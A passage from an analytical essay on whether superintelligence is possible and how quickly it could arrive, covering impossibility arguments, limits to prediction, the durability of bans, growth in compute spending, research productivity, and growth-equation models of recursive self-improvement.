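where *n* measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If people might do any of 5 things out of a possible 100, guessing works 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

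The proof relies on another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The problem consists of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to tell which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could run it on these inputs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that a perfect predictor exists. The method would then solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

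"Impossible" here depends on the assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, which is widely believed but unproven. It means that the time required becomes unmanageable as situations grow more complex, not that small cases are hard. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that impressive systems are "decoys".

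Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof, and the journal that had published the proof printed his criticism in 2026. Dr Ingenia's task begins with examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on any examples a computer can efficiently generate, including ones produced by a cipher. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s, and leaves open whether one can learn human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people choosing a chess move nearly always obey the rules.

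Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the argument with "ImageNet labels". ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they depict. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks were doing so by 2012. It would even prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The networks succeeded partly because their design suited natural images, and a proof about human behaviour would have to rule out a design similarly suited to that behaviour.

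To repair the proof, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ciphers, but they usually do complicated calculations on paper, and learning becomes easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out a secret key, no method could learn the cipher, but this would reveal little about human thought. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, that human-level AI is learnable.

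Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule out other routes to superintelligence. In the proof, Dr Ingenia has only samples of behaviour, whereas someone copying a brain would also have information about how it works. A superintelligence also would not need to resemble people to outperform them. For example, a machine might design better drugs than any chemist without being able to predict what a chemist would do.

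In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. If physical processes on Earth produced human-level language, and producing it is intractable, then either the unproven assumption is false or humanity is an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption. But given the observation selection effect, our existence alone can't rule out such an accident, so this argument is weaker than his criticism of the proof.

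### How much room there is above the human level

If the world is too chaotic to predict, a machine that matched people might have little room to improve. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made this argument, which Kaj Sotala examines in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If these errors doubled every day, extending a useful forecast by one day would take measurements twice as precise, and extending it by ten days would take measurements about a thousand times as precise. Computing power cannot replace the missing precision. If politics and markets work the same way, a superintelligence might predict them hardly any better than people do.

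Sotala accepts that these limits exist and asks whether people are anywhere near them. Research on expertise gives mixed evidence. In 1992 James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots, and others in which they perform badly, including stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. The successful experts mostly face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right.

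Practice cannot improve predictions where there are no reliable cues to learn from, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events offer experts practically none. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have predicted the sex of those eggs from the state of the world in 1880, and it is hard to see how a superintelligence could have either.

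Over shorter periods, some people forecast much better than others. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a given date. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead.

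The project scored forecasts from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other volunteers 0.37. A year later, the superforecasters scored 0.07. Someone who always gave the actual outcome a probability of about 81 per cent would score 0.07, while someone who always gave it about 65 per cent would score 0.25. The questions changed from year to year, so the improvement may partly reflect easier questions.

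Shanteau listed intelligence analysis among the professions with poor performance, yet amateurs with better methods outperformed the analysts. At least some of the poor performance therefore came from the analysts rather than from the unpredictability of the world. This doesn't show how far a machine could surpass the best superforecasters, who may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted on some questions. Sotala goes further, concluding that limits to prediction do not put much of a ceiling on AI.

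His conclusion seems right for most kinds of work, because little of it consists of forecasting distant events. Proving a theorem or designing an engine does not require predicting politics. Skill can help even in very uncertain activities, and Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. A fast machine could also revise its plans whenever something unexpected happened, so it would not have to predict everything.

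There may still be tasks on which nothing could greatly outperform people. Bostrom's "virtually all" and the "optimal" grade on Yudkowsky's scale both allow for a few of these.

### Whether "far above human" means anything

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted by The Week, reject the question of whether humans or AI are more intelligent. They argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems, and depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long. On this view, calling something "much more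 intelligent than a human" is like calling an animal "much better adapted than a fish", which means nothing unless you specify where the animal has to live.

Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale of intelligence, because it compares performance one domain at a time. Morris and colleagues (2024), whose definition Panigrahy and Sharan quote, take a similar approach. Their highest level of AI, artificial superintelligence, outperforms "100% of humans" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Suppose we compare a machine's scores on a thousand tasks with the best human score on each. If the machine is far ahead on 990 of them, it is superintelligent by this standard, and nobody has to decide how a point in chess compares with a point in cookery.

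The comparison still involves some judgement, because someone has to choose the tasks. A list with fifty kinds of board game would favour a chess program. "Far ahead" also needs a measure for each task, such as speed or error rate. Chalmers's AI++ has a bigger problem because it assumes a single scale.

Riemer and Peter are right that a single number describes the AI systems of 2026 badly, and that people who read fluent text too easily imagine a mind catching up with their own. But the task-by-task definition still applies to these systems, and by that definition they are clearly not superintelligent, because they do worse than people at too many things, including continual learning.

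The current gaps in AI's abilities may not be permanent. Patel argues that wherever developers could check the answers and let AI practise thousands of times, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. His examples are programming contests and well-defined mathematical problems. Both offer the quick, clear feedback that Shanteau's successful experts also had. Machines may therefore take much longer to master work with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as choosing staff or advising a government. People are often bad at this work too, so the human standard may not be very high.

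### Prohibition and collapse

Superintelligence might also be possible but never arrive because something prevents it, which Chalmers would call a defeater. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe. The signatories were asking for a delay of unknown length, not a permanent ban.

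A ban on superintelligence will eventually collapse if it has any constant chance of collapsing each year, however small. Even to last for centuries, it has to be extremely stable. If the yearly chance of collapse is *h*, the ban's chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, *h* can be no more than about 1 in 950, and for five centuries, no more than about 1 in 4,750.

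Vinge thought that competition would defeat a ban much sooner. In a 1993 essay quoted by Noahpinion, he argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to hold even if every government was terrified of the outcome. Noah Smith thinks frightened governments could still slow progress, though not stop it completely. But he estimates that halving the pace would only delay an intelligence explosion from, say, 2032 to 2037.

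Some people who doubt that superintelligence is coming also expect attempts to stop AI development to fail. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) considers superintelligence speculative, yet blames "deep structural forces" in the economy for the repeated failure of calls for a moratorium. In a Substack post quoted by The Week, Marcus says greed is the main reason people don't shut AI down.

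Vinge's argument is strongest when each country expects to gain by building superintelligence first. It is weaker if governments come to believe that a superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, because they would then see nothing to gain by building it. But they would all have to keep believing this, and cheaper computers would make projects easier to hide.

A ban could last forever only if its risk of collapse fell over time. If that risk were 1 per cent in the first year and shrank by a twentieth each year after, the ban would have about an 82 per cent chance of never collapsing. Human institutions rarely become that stable, but an AI that enforced the ban, like the AI nanny that Goertzel proposed, might.

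The collapse of civilisation would also rule out superintelligence permanently if it led to human extinction. After a lesser disaster, survivors could eventually start again, although they might find it harder because earlier generations had already burned the most accessible coal and oil, which could delay them by centuries. The fuel shortage would be a permanent barrier only if superintelligence needed enormous amounts of energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so scarce energy is more likely to rule out data centres like today's than intelligent machines in general.

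### Which barriers would last

| Claimed barrier | How long it would last, if real |
|---|---|
| Nobody can model complex systems well enough (Landgrebe and Smith) | Permanently, for anything that runs algorithms |
| Human thought is not computable (Penrose) | Permanently for ordinary computers, but perhaps not for machines that use the same physics as brains |
| The future is too chaotic to predict | Permanently, but only for some tasks |
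| Extinction, or a ban that keeps getting more stable | Permanently |
| An ordinary ban, a recoverable collapse or a shortage of fuel | Years to centuries |
| Human behaviour is intractable to learn (van Rooij and colleagues) | As long as developers rely on learning from examples of behaviour |
| AI cannot keep learning from its work | Until someone finds a better method |

Intelligence has no single scale, but the table leaves this out because it affects how to describe a superintelligence, not whether anyone can build one.

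Only permanent barriers reduce the maximum probability of superintelligence in a long-range forecast. Limits to prediction reduce it very little because they don't affect most tasks. It would be much lower if Penrose, or Landgrebe and Smith, were right, but they don't convincingly explain why a machine could not do what a brain does. Their arguments justify leaving some chance that superintelligence is impossible, but nowhere near 90 per cent. Extinction and a self-reinforcing ban are easier to take seriously as permanent barriers, since neither requires human brains to have an ability that machines can never acquire.

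## Whether steady progress would be enough

If nothing rules superintelligence out, people might reach it through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million after twenty. If it doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Over a century, the exact pace matters less than whether the growth continues.

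Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than its participants think. He points out that nobody calls AI's rapid progress in mathematics since 2023 an explosion. Smith expects that if the same pace continues, AI will become superhuman in most domains in "a fairly small number of years". He thinks AI can probably master robotics with today's methods too, so it will "basically look like a god within our lifetimes" whether or not it ever improves itself explosively.

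Smith also doubts that steady gains in AI's abilities would feel steady. Businesses usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity then jumps for a short time. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines. Steady gains in AI's abilities could therefore cause abrupt changes in one industry after another.

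Smith's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "most domains" is less than Bostrom's "virtually all" and a machine can beat people without greatly exceeding them. He also uses the vocabulary loosely. In an earlier post on Noahpinion, he remarked that little had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", but the later post treats the explosion as an open question. Most importantly, his argument depends on progress continuing at its present pace, and his main evidence that it will is a chart of past progress.

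### What is growing, and how fast

The chart shows Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score per model. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. This is linear growth, so the index doesn't show AI becoming twice as intelligent every year, and the thousandfold growth in the opening example doesn't apply to it.

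In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes AI's gains as steady but dependent on exponentially increasing inputs. For example, developers must use about a million times as much computing in training to halve one standard measure of a language model's errors.

OpenAI published a graph in which its computing and its revenue both roughly triple each year. Ord points out that the graph doesn't make clear whether the computing was used to train models, run them or both. He also doubts OpenAI's suggestion that more computing causes higher revenue, and thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much computing the company can afford.

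Investment is growing more slowly than OpenAI's computing, but still very fast. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, so money is not the only constraint.

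Electricity is another limit. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, reported that the cloud company Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly tripling its capacity in about two years to more than 10 gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes. If a company with 10 gigawatts kept tripling its capacity every two years, after about seven years it would need roughly 500 gigawatts, which is the average electricity use of the whole United States today.

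### How long spending can keep growing

In spring 2026, Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at up to $725 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026) calculated that this was 77 per cent more than in 2025. If spending grew at that rate for nine more years, it would reach about $124 trillion a year, slightly more than the world now produces. Even if world output grew by 5 per cent a year, spending would catch up with it less than a year later.

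The table shows how long spending could grow at different rates before it reached a tenth of world output, or all of it. In the table, spending starts at $725 billion and world output stays at $120 trillion.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years to reach a tenth of world output | Years to equal world output |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 5 | 9 |
| 31% | 10 | 19 |
| 10% | 29 | 54 |

The middle row matches what analysts expect. Fortune (2026) reported average forecasts of about $724 billion for 2026 and nearly $950 billion for 2027, a rise of 31 per cent. Bank of America's estimates are higher, at up to $1,163 billion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

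The companies' capital spending already takes up almost all the cash their businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion and brought in $498 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Spending had risen by 93 per cent in a year, but cash by only 24 per cent. To keep increasing their spending this fast, the companies must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. LaC News24 reported that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months. Oracle expects its own capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall.

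Computing can continue to grow after spending stops growing, as long as engineers keep finding ways to make chips cheaper. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, although it rose by 30 per cent over four months in early 2026. At the historical rate, a fixed budget would buy 35 times as much computing after ten years. If the budget also grew by 77 per cent a year, it would buy about 10,000 times as much, so an end to spending growth would slow the growth in computing enormously.

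### Ideas that get harder to find

Improving chips has required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth for ever. One test of this is the number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip. That number has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year.

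"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the semiconductor industry's research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, this effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same rate, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to growth as before. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to maintain that growth rate.

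The figure depends on whose research is counted. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold fall on the narrowest count across the industry and a 352-fold fall when they included only Intel and AMD. The second figure is a poor guide to the whole industry, because Intel did less than half a per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

The pattern extends beyond chips. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research productivity fell for nearly every combination of crop and measure they tried. New kinds of product might have made up for slowing progress in old ones, so they also examined the American economy as a whole. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

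Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to treating exponential growth as the normal case. The latest doubling of chip density added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, so one would expect it to take more researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, conceding that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. The objection matters here because superintelligence requires AI to reach a certain level of ability, not to grow exponentially forever.

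Jones's own work makes it possible to estimate what happens without a growing workforce. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses the equation

growth rate of *A* = α*N*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *N* is the number of people looking for them, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and setting it to 1 means that twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. If *A* is chip density, the figures above imply that β is about 0.19, because productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent.

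If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 according to this equation, instead of about 3 million-fold. Its growth rate would have dropped from 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent by then. Progress would have been much slower but still substantial, and it would have continued after 2014.

### Who would do the research

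The result is different if the number of researchers shrinks. In rich countries, women already have fewer than two children on average, and Jones takes seriously the possibility that the world's population will eventually decline. If it fell by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future generations together would do only as much work as today's population could do in 100 years. Knowledge would therefore level off instead of rising without limit.

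Jones assumes that income per person initially grows by 1 per cent a year, and finds that it would eventually level off at about 2.7 times today's level if ideas did not get harder to find. If they got harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, income would level off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. In both cases, the stock of ideas would take roughly a century or more to get halfway to its limit.

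These figures are for the whole economy, and AI research could do better for a long time by recruiting people from other fields. Even without those recruits, a century of research at today's level of effort might be enough to produce superintelligence. A shrinking population is therefore a weak reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century. It matters more to someone who thinks superintelligence will take many centuries of research.

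It would matter much less if AI did the research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes a passage on the prospect that AI "could augment or even replace people as researchers". The size of the research workforce would then depend on the supply of computing instead of the birth rate. Todd estimates that the world's computing could already do the work of about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. If computing prices fell at the historical rate, a fixed budget would buy twice as many of these workers every two years, whereas the chip industry needed to double its effort only every ten years.

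On those figures, AI workers could keep progress steady long after the supply of human researchers began to shrink, even if ideas got harder to find considerably faster than they did in chips. Whether AI workers would also cause runaway progress depends on how their improvement feeds back into research.

But machines would first have to be able to do the whole job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. The slow human steps limit the pace of the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

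Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of economic growth around this idea. In a talk that February, they presented three versions. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, which is a finite-time singularity. If people permanently keep some tasks, growth slows in the long run. In the third version, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears. In all three, explosive growth takes decades to arrive because of the weak links. The model measures income, not intelligence, so it doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it suggests that automating most of a process may speed it up much less than people expect.

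### The case for several more decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used limits like these to argue for a longer wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025). In April 2025, he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people can do remotely, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take ten years or less. This milestone is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence.

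Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do from home. He took that as a rough guide to how much revenue AI would have to generate to replace them. If the revenue of Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach this level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation.

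He also compared AI's computing power with that of human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. He estimated that a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup>, so the chips matched only four million brains. If chips kept improving at the usual rate, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. This comparison depends heavily on his estimate for a brain and on his assumption that AI will need at least as much computing power as a person to do the same work.

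So far, revenue growth has not slowed as Erdil expected. In August 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, 106 per cent more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, its yearly revenue would pass $20 trillion in under six years. That is about a sixth of the world's present output, which suggests that Erdil was right that growth would have to slow, but expected it too soon.

Ord expects a slowdown sooner, but is less specific about it. In the *Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He gives a reason for each of the main ways that developers use more computing. Developers are running short of high-quality human writing to train models on. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, had room in early 2026 for perhaps two more tenfold increases in computing. Letting a model work longer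 on each question makes every answer more expensive. He thinks additional computing may become about half as important to AI progress as it was.

He adds that reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks that a computer can score. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than at other work. If so, the straight line on Epoch AI's chart overstates progress towards an AI that excels at virtually everything. That is a serious problem for Smith's argument, which extends the line to most domains.

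The usual reply is that better methods will make up for the lost scaling. This has happened before. Todd notes that the capability index began to rise faster in early 2024, just when many people were saying that training on more text had stopped working. Ord himself accepts that new methods might keep arriving, so that progress comes as a series of S-shaped curves, each starting as the last one flattens. Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research still has plenty of "low-hanging fruit" that persistent automated researchers could collect.

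Erdil is less optimistic about efficiency gains because many of them take large experiments to discover and work only in very large models. If so, a shortage of computing power would also slow the search for ways to use less of it. The figures for the American economy are another reason for caution, because new technologies kept arriving there too, but maintaining the growth rate took more and more research. The reply gives good grounds for expecting progress to continue, but not at the pace of 2024 to 2026.

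### A slower climb or a plateau

Slower progress could still lead to superintelligence, unless it levels off too soon. Suppose that the capability index gains 14 points next year, and compare four invented patterns for the years that follow:

| Yearly gain after the first year | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points | 140 | 1,400 | None |
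| Shrinks by 5% each year | 112 | 278 | 280 |
| Shrinks by 30% each year | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| 14 divided by the number of the year (14, 7, 4.7, ...) | 41 | 73 | None |

For comparison, Epoch AI's scores rose by about 41 points between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026. Nobody knows what score would correspond to superintelligence, or whether the index could measure it. But if superintelligence required another 60 points, AI would reach it in the fifth year whether yearly gains held steady or shrank by 5 per cent a year. Under the pattern in the last row, it would take 41 years. If the gains shrank by 30 per cent a year, AI would never reach it.

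A limit therefore matters only if it is below the target, and the limit in the second row is far above the invented target. Progress in the last row has no limit, but it would take about 700 years to reach a target 100 points away instead of 60. Over a century or two, progress that slow would fall short of the target, just as it would if it had levelled off below it.

Limits on money and electricity would probably slow progress rather than stop it, because a fixed budget still buys more computing as chips improve. A true plateau would need another cause, such as a shrinking research workforce that AI could not replace, or a set of methods with no successor. It would also be hard to recognise, because if the index stopped rising for ten years, researchers might have reached the last S-curve or just not have found the next one.

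## How self-improvement could become an explosion

Under steady progress, AI improves about as fast as people, money and chips allow. An intelligence explosion would also require each improvement to speed up the next. Whether that could happen depends on how much better a more intelligent system is at building its successor, and on how long each successor takes to build.

### The proportionality thesis

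Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, but he did not say how much better. Chalmers filled this gap with the proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, it can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The forty-ninth machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such ratios make sense.

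Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to resist his argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be much better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion because the sequence levels off about 21 per cent above the human level.

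Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. The example shows that talent matters a great deal, but the computers of Turing's time were not more intelligent than he was, so it provides little evidence about whether each gain in intelligence would keep producing a proportional further gain.

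A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied Good's argument. If people could train a "superteacher", better at teaching than anyone alive, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, because the human brain limits what they can learn. AI designers can change the machine itself, so they may avoid that particular limit. The parody still shows that a skill can be used to improve that same skill without leading to an explosion.

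The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But it leaves open how long each generation takes. If each machine took a decade to design the next, the forty-nine steps above would take almost five centuries.

### The growth equation

The usual way to bring in time is the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

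where *A* is the AI's capability and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The returns exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed at which it rises. If *r* is 0.5, doubling capability raises that speed by only 41 per cent, and if *r* is 1.5, the speed almost triples.

If *k* and the starting capability are both 1, the solution for *r* = 1.5 is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)<sup>2</sup>. The term in brackets shrinks to zero at time 2, so *A* becomes infinite then.

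| *r* | Solution | At time 1 | At time 1.9 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> | 2.25 | 3.8 | 18 |
| 1 | *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | 2.72 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> | 4 | 400 | 1.8 |

The curves are still fairly close at time 1. Much of the difference appears just before the last curve becomes infinite. It rises from 100 to 400 in a tenth of a unit of time, then passes every finite number in the next tenth.

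The last column matters most over centuries. Even with *r* at 0.5, capability eventually rises a hundredfold, and nothing in the equation makes it level off. Superintelligence could therefore still arrive with an exponent below 1, even though such an exponent rules out an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising while the number of people and the amount of computing stay fixed. In the equation above, any exponent over 1 produces both, but in later refinements one can occur without the other.

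### Where the exponent comes from

Economists get the exponent from the research equation that Jones uses for technology in general. Multiplying both sides of his equation by *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = α*N*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

As before, *N* is the number of researchers, λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant α is each researcher's productivity. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so people alone would never cause an explosion in this model.

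AI changes the result because it can supply the researchers. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research on a stock of computing *C*, the workforce *N* equals *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = α*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If the stock of computing stays fixed, the returns exponent is 1 + λ − β. The λ is added because better software now also enlarges the workforce. Progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, because the exponent is then above 1.

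Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers. Together they work only 1.62 times as fast as before, because some of their work is duplicated, and harder problems slow them by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate still rises by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.9 instead, harder problems would slow them by a factor of 1.87. The growth rate would fall by about 13 per cent, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

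Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI able to do all of AI research could set off this kind of acceleration without any additional chips. Their condition is that software efficiency doubles more than once when total research effort doubles. The number of doublings is λ/β in this model. They also call this ratio *r*, but it is not the returns exponent. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Both give the same threshold because they pass 1 at the same point.

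Much of this work focuses on software because software improvements can feed back into research faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper on preparing for that possibility, points out that a company can use improved software for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

An exponent above 1 is not enough to predict how much an explosion would achieve. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore also considers the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. An invented example shows why the distance matters. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. If software can improve only fourfold, it reaches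 its limit in about 10 months, compared with 12 at a steady pace. Hardly anyone would call that an explosion. If it can improve a thousandfold, it reaches its limit in about 20 months instead of five years.

### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

The standard equation makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord examined cases where the speed of progress depends on capability, but not as a simple power. He found that growth can eventually outrun every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

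His main example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Starting from 2, capability reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4, but it remains finite at all times.

The difference is how quickly the doubling times shrink. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into two units of time. With *A* log *A*, the doubling times also shrink, but roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Those fractions add up to an infinite total, so infinitely many doublings would take for ever.

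Growth like this could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share more discoveries. If each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of *A*, the group's output rises as *A* log *A*. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation in 2003, because Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

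Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and even mild diminishing returns could slow growth to exponential or less, so this result would have little importance on its own.

### The time each round takes

Ord's more important objection is that self-improvement happens in steps rather than continuously, because someone has to train a model or make a chip before it can help with the next one. He compares this to the howl from a microphone that is too close to its own loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to get back to the microphone. For AI, the steps might last months or years. Ord calls the time taken by each trip round the loop the *generation time*.

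These steps can turn an infinite result into a finite one. With an exponent of 2 and a starting capability of 1, the continuous equation becomes infinite at time 1. If AI instead improves only once per unit of time, and each improvement equals the square of its present capability, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but capability is still finite at time 5 because only five finite improvements have been added.

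Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero, and do so quickly enough. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no singularity however much AI improves in each round. If the rounds shrink only a little faster, their total length is finite, and capability becomes infinite as long as the improvements, however small, add up without limit.

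In the table, capability doubles in every round and the first round takes six months. The table compares what happens if every round takes six months, if each round takes half as long as the one before, and if rounds shorten in the same way but never take less than one month.

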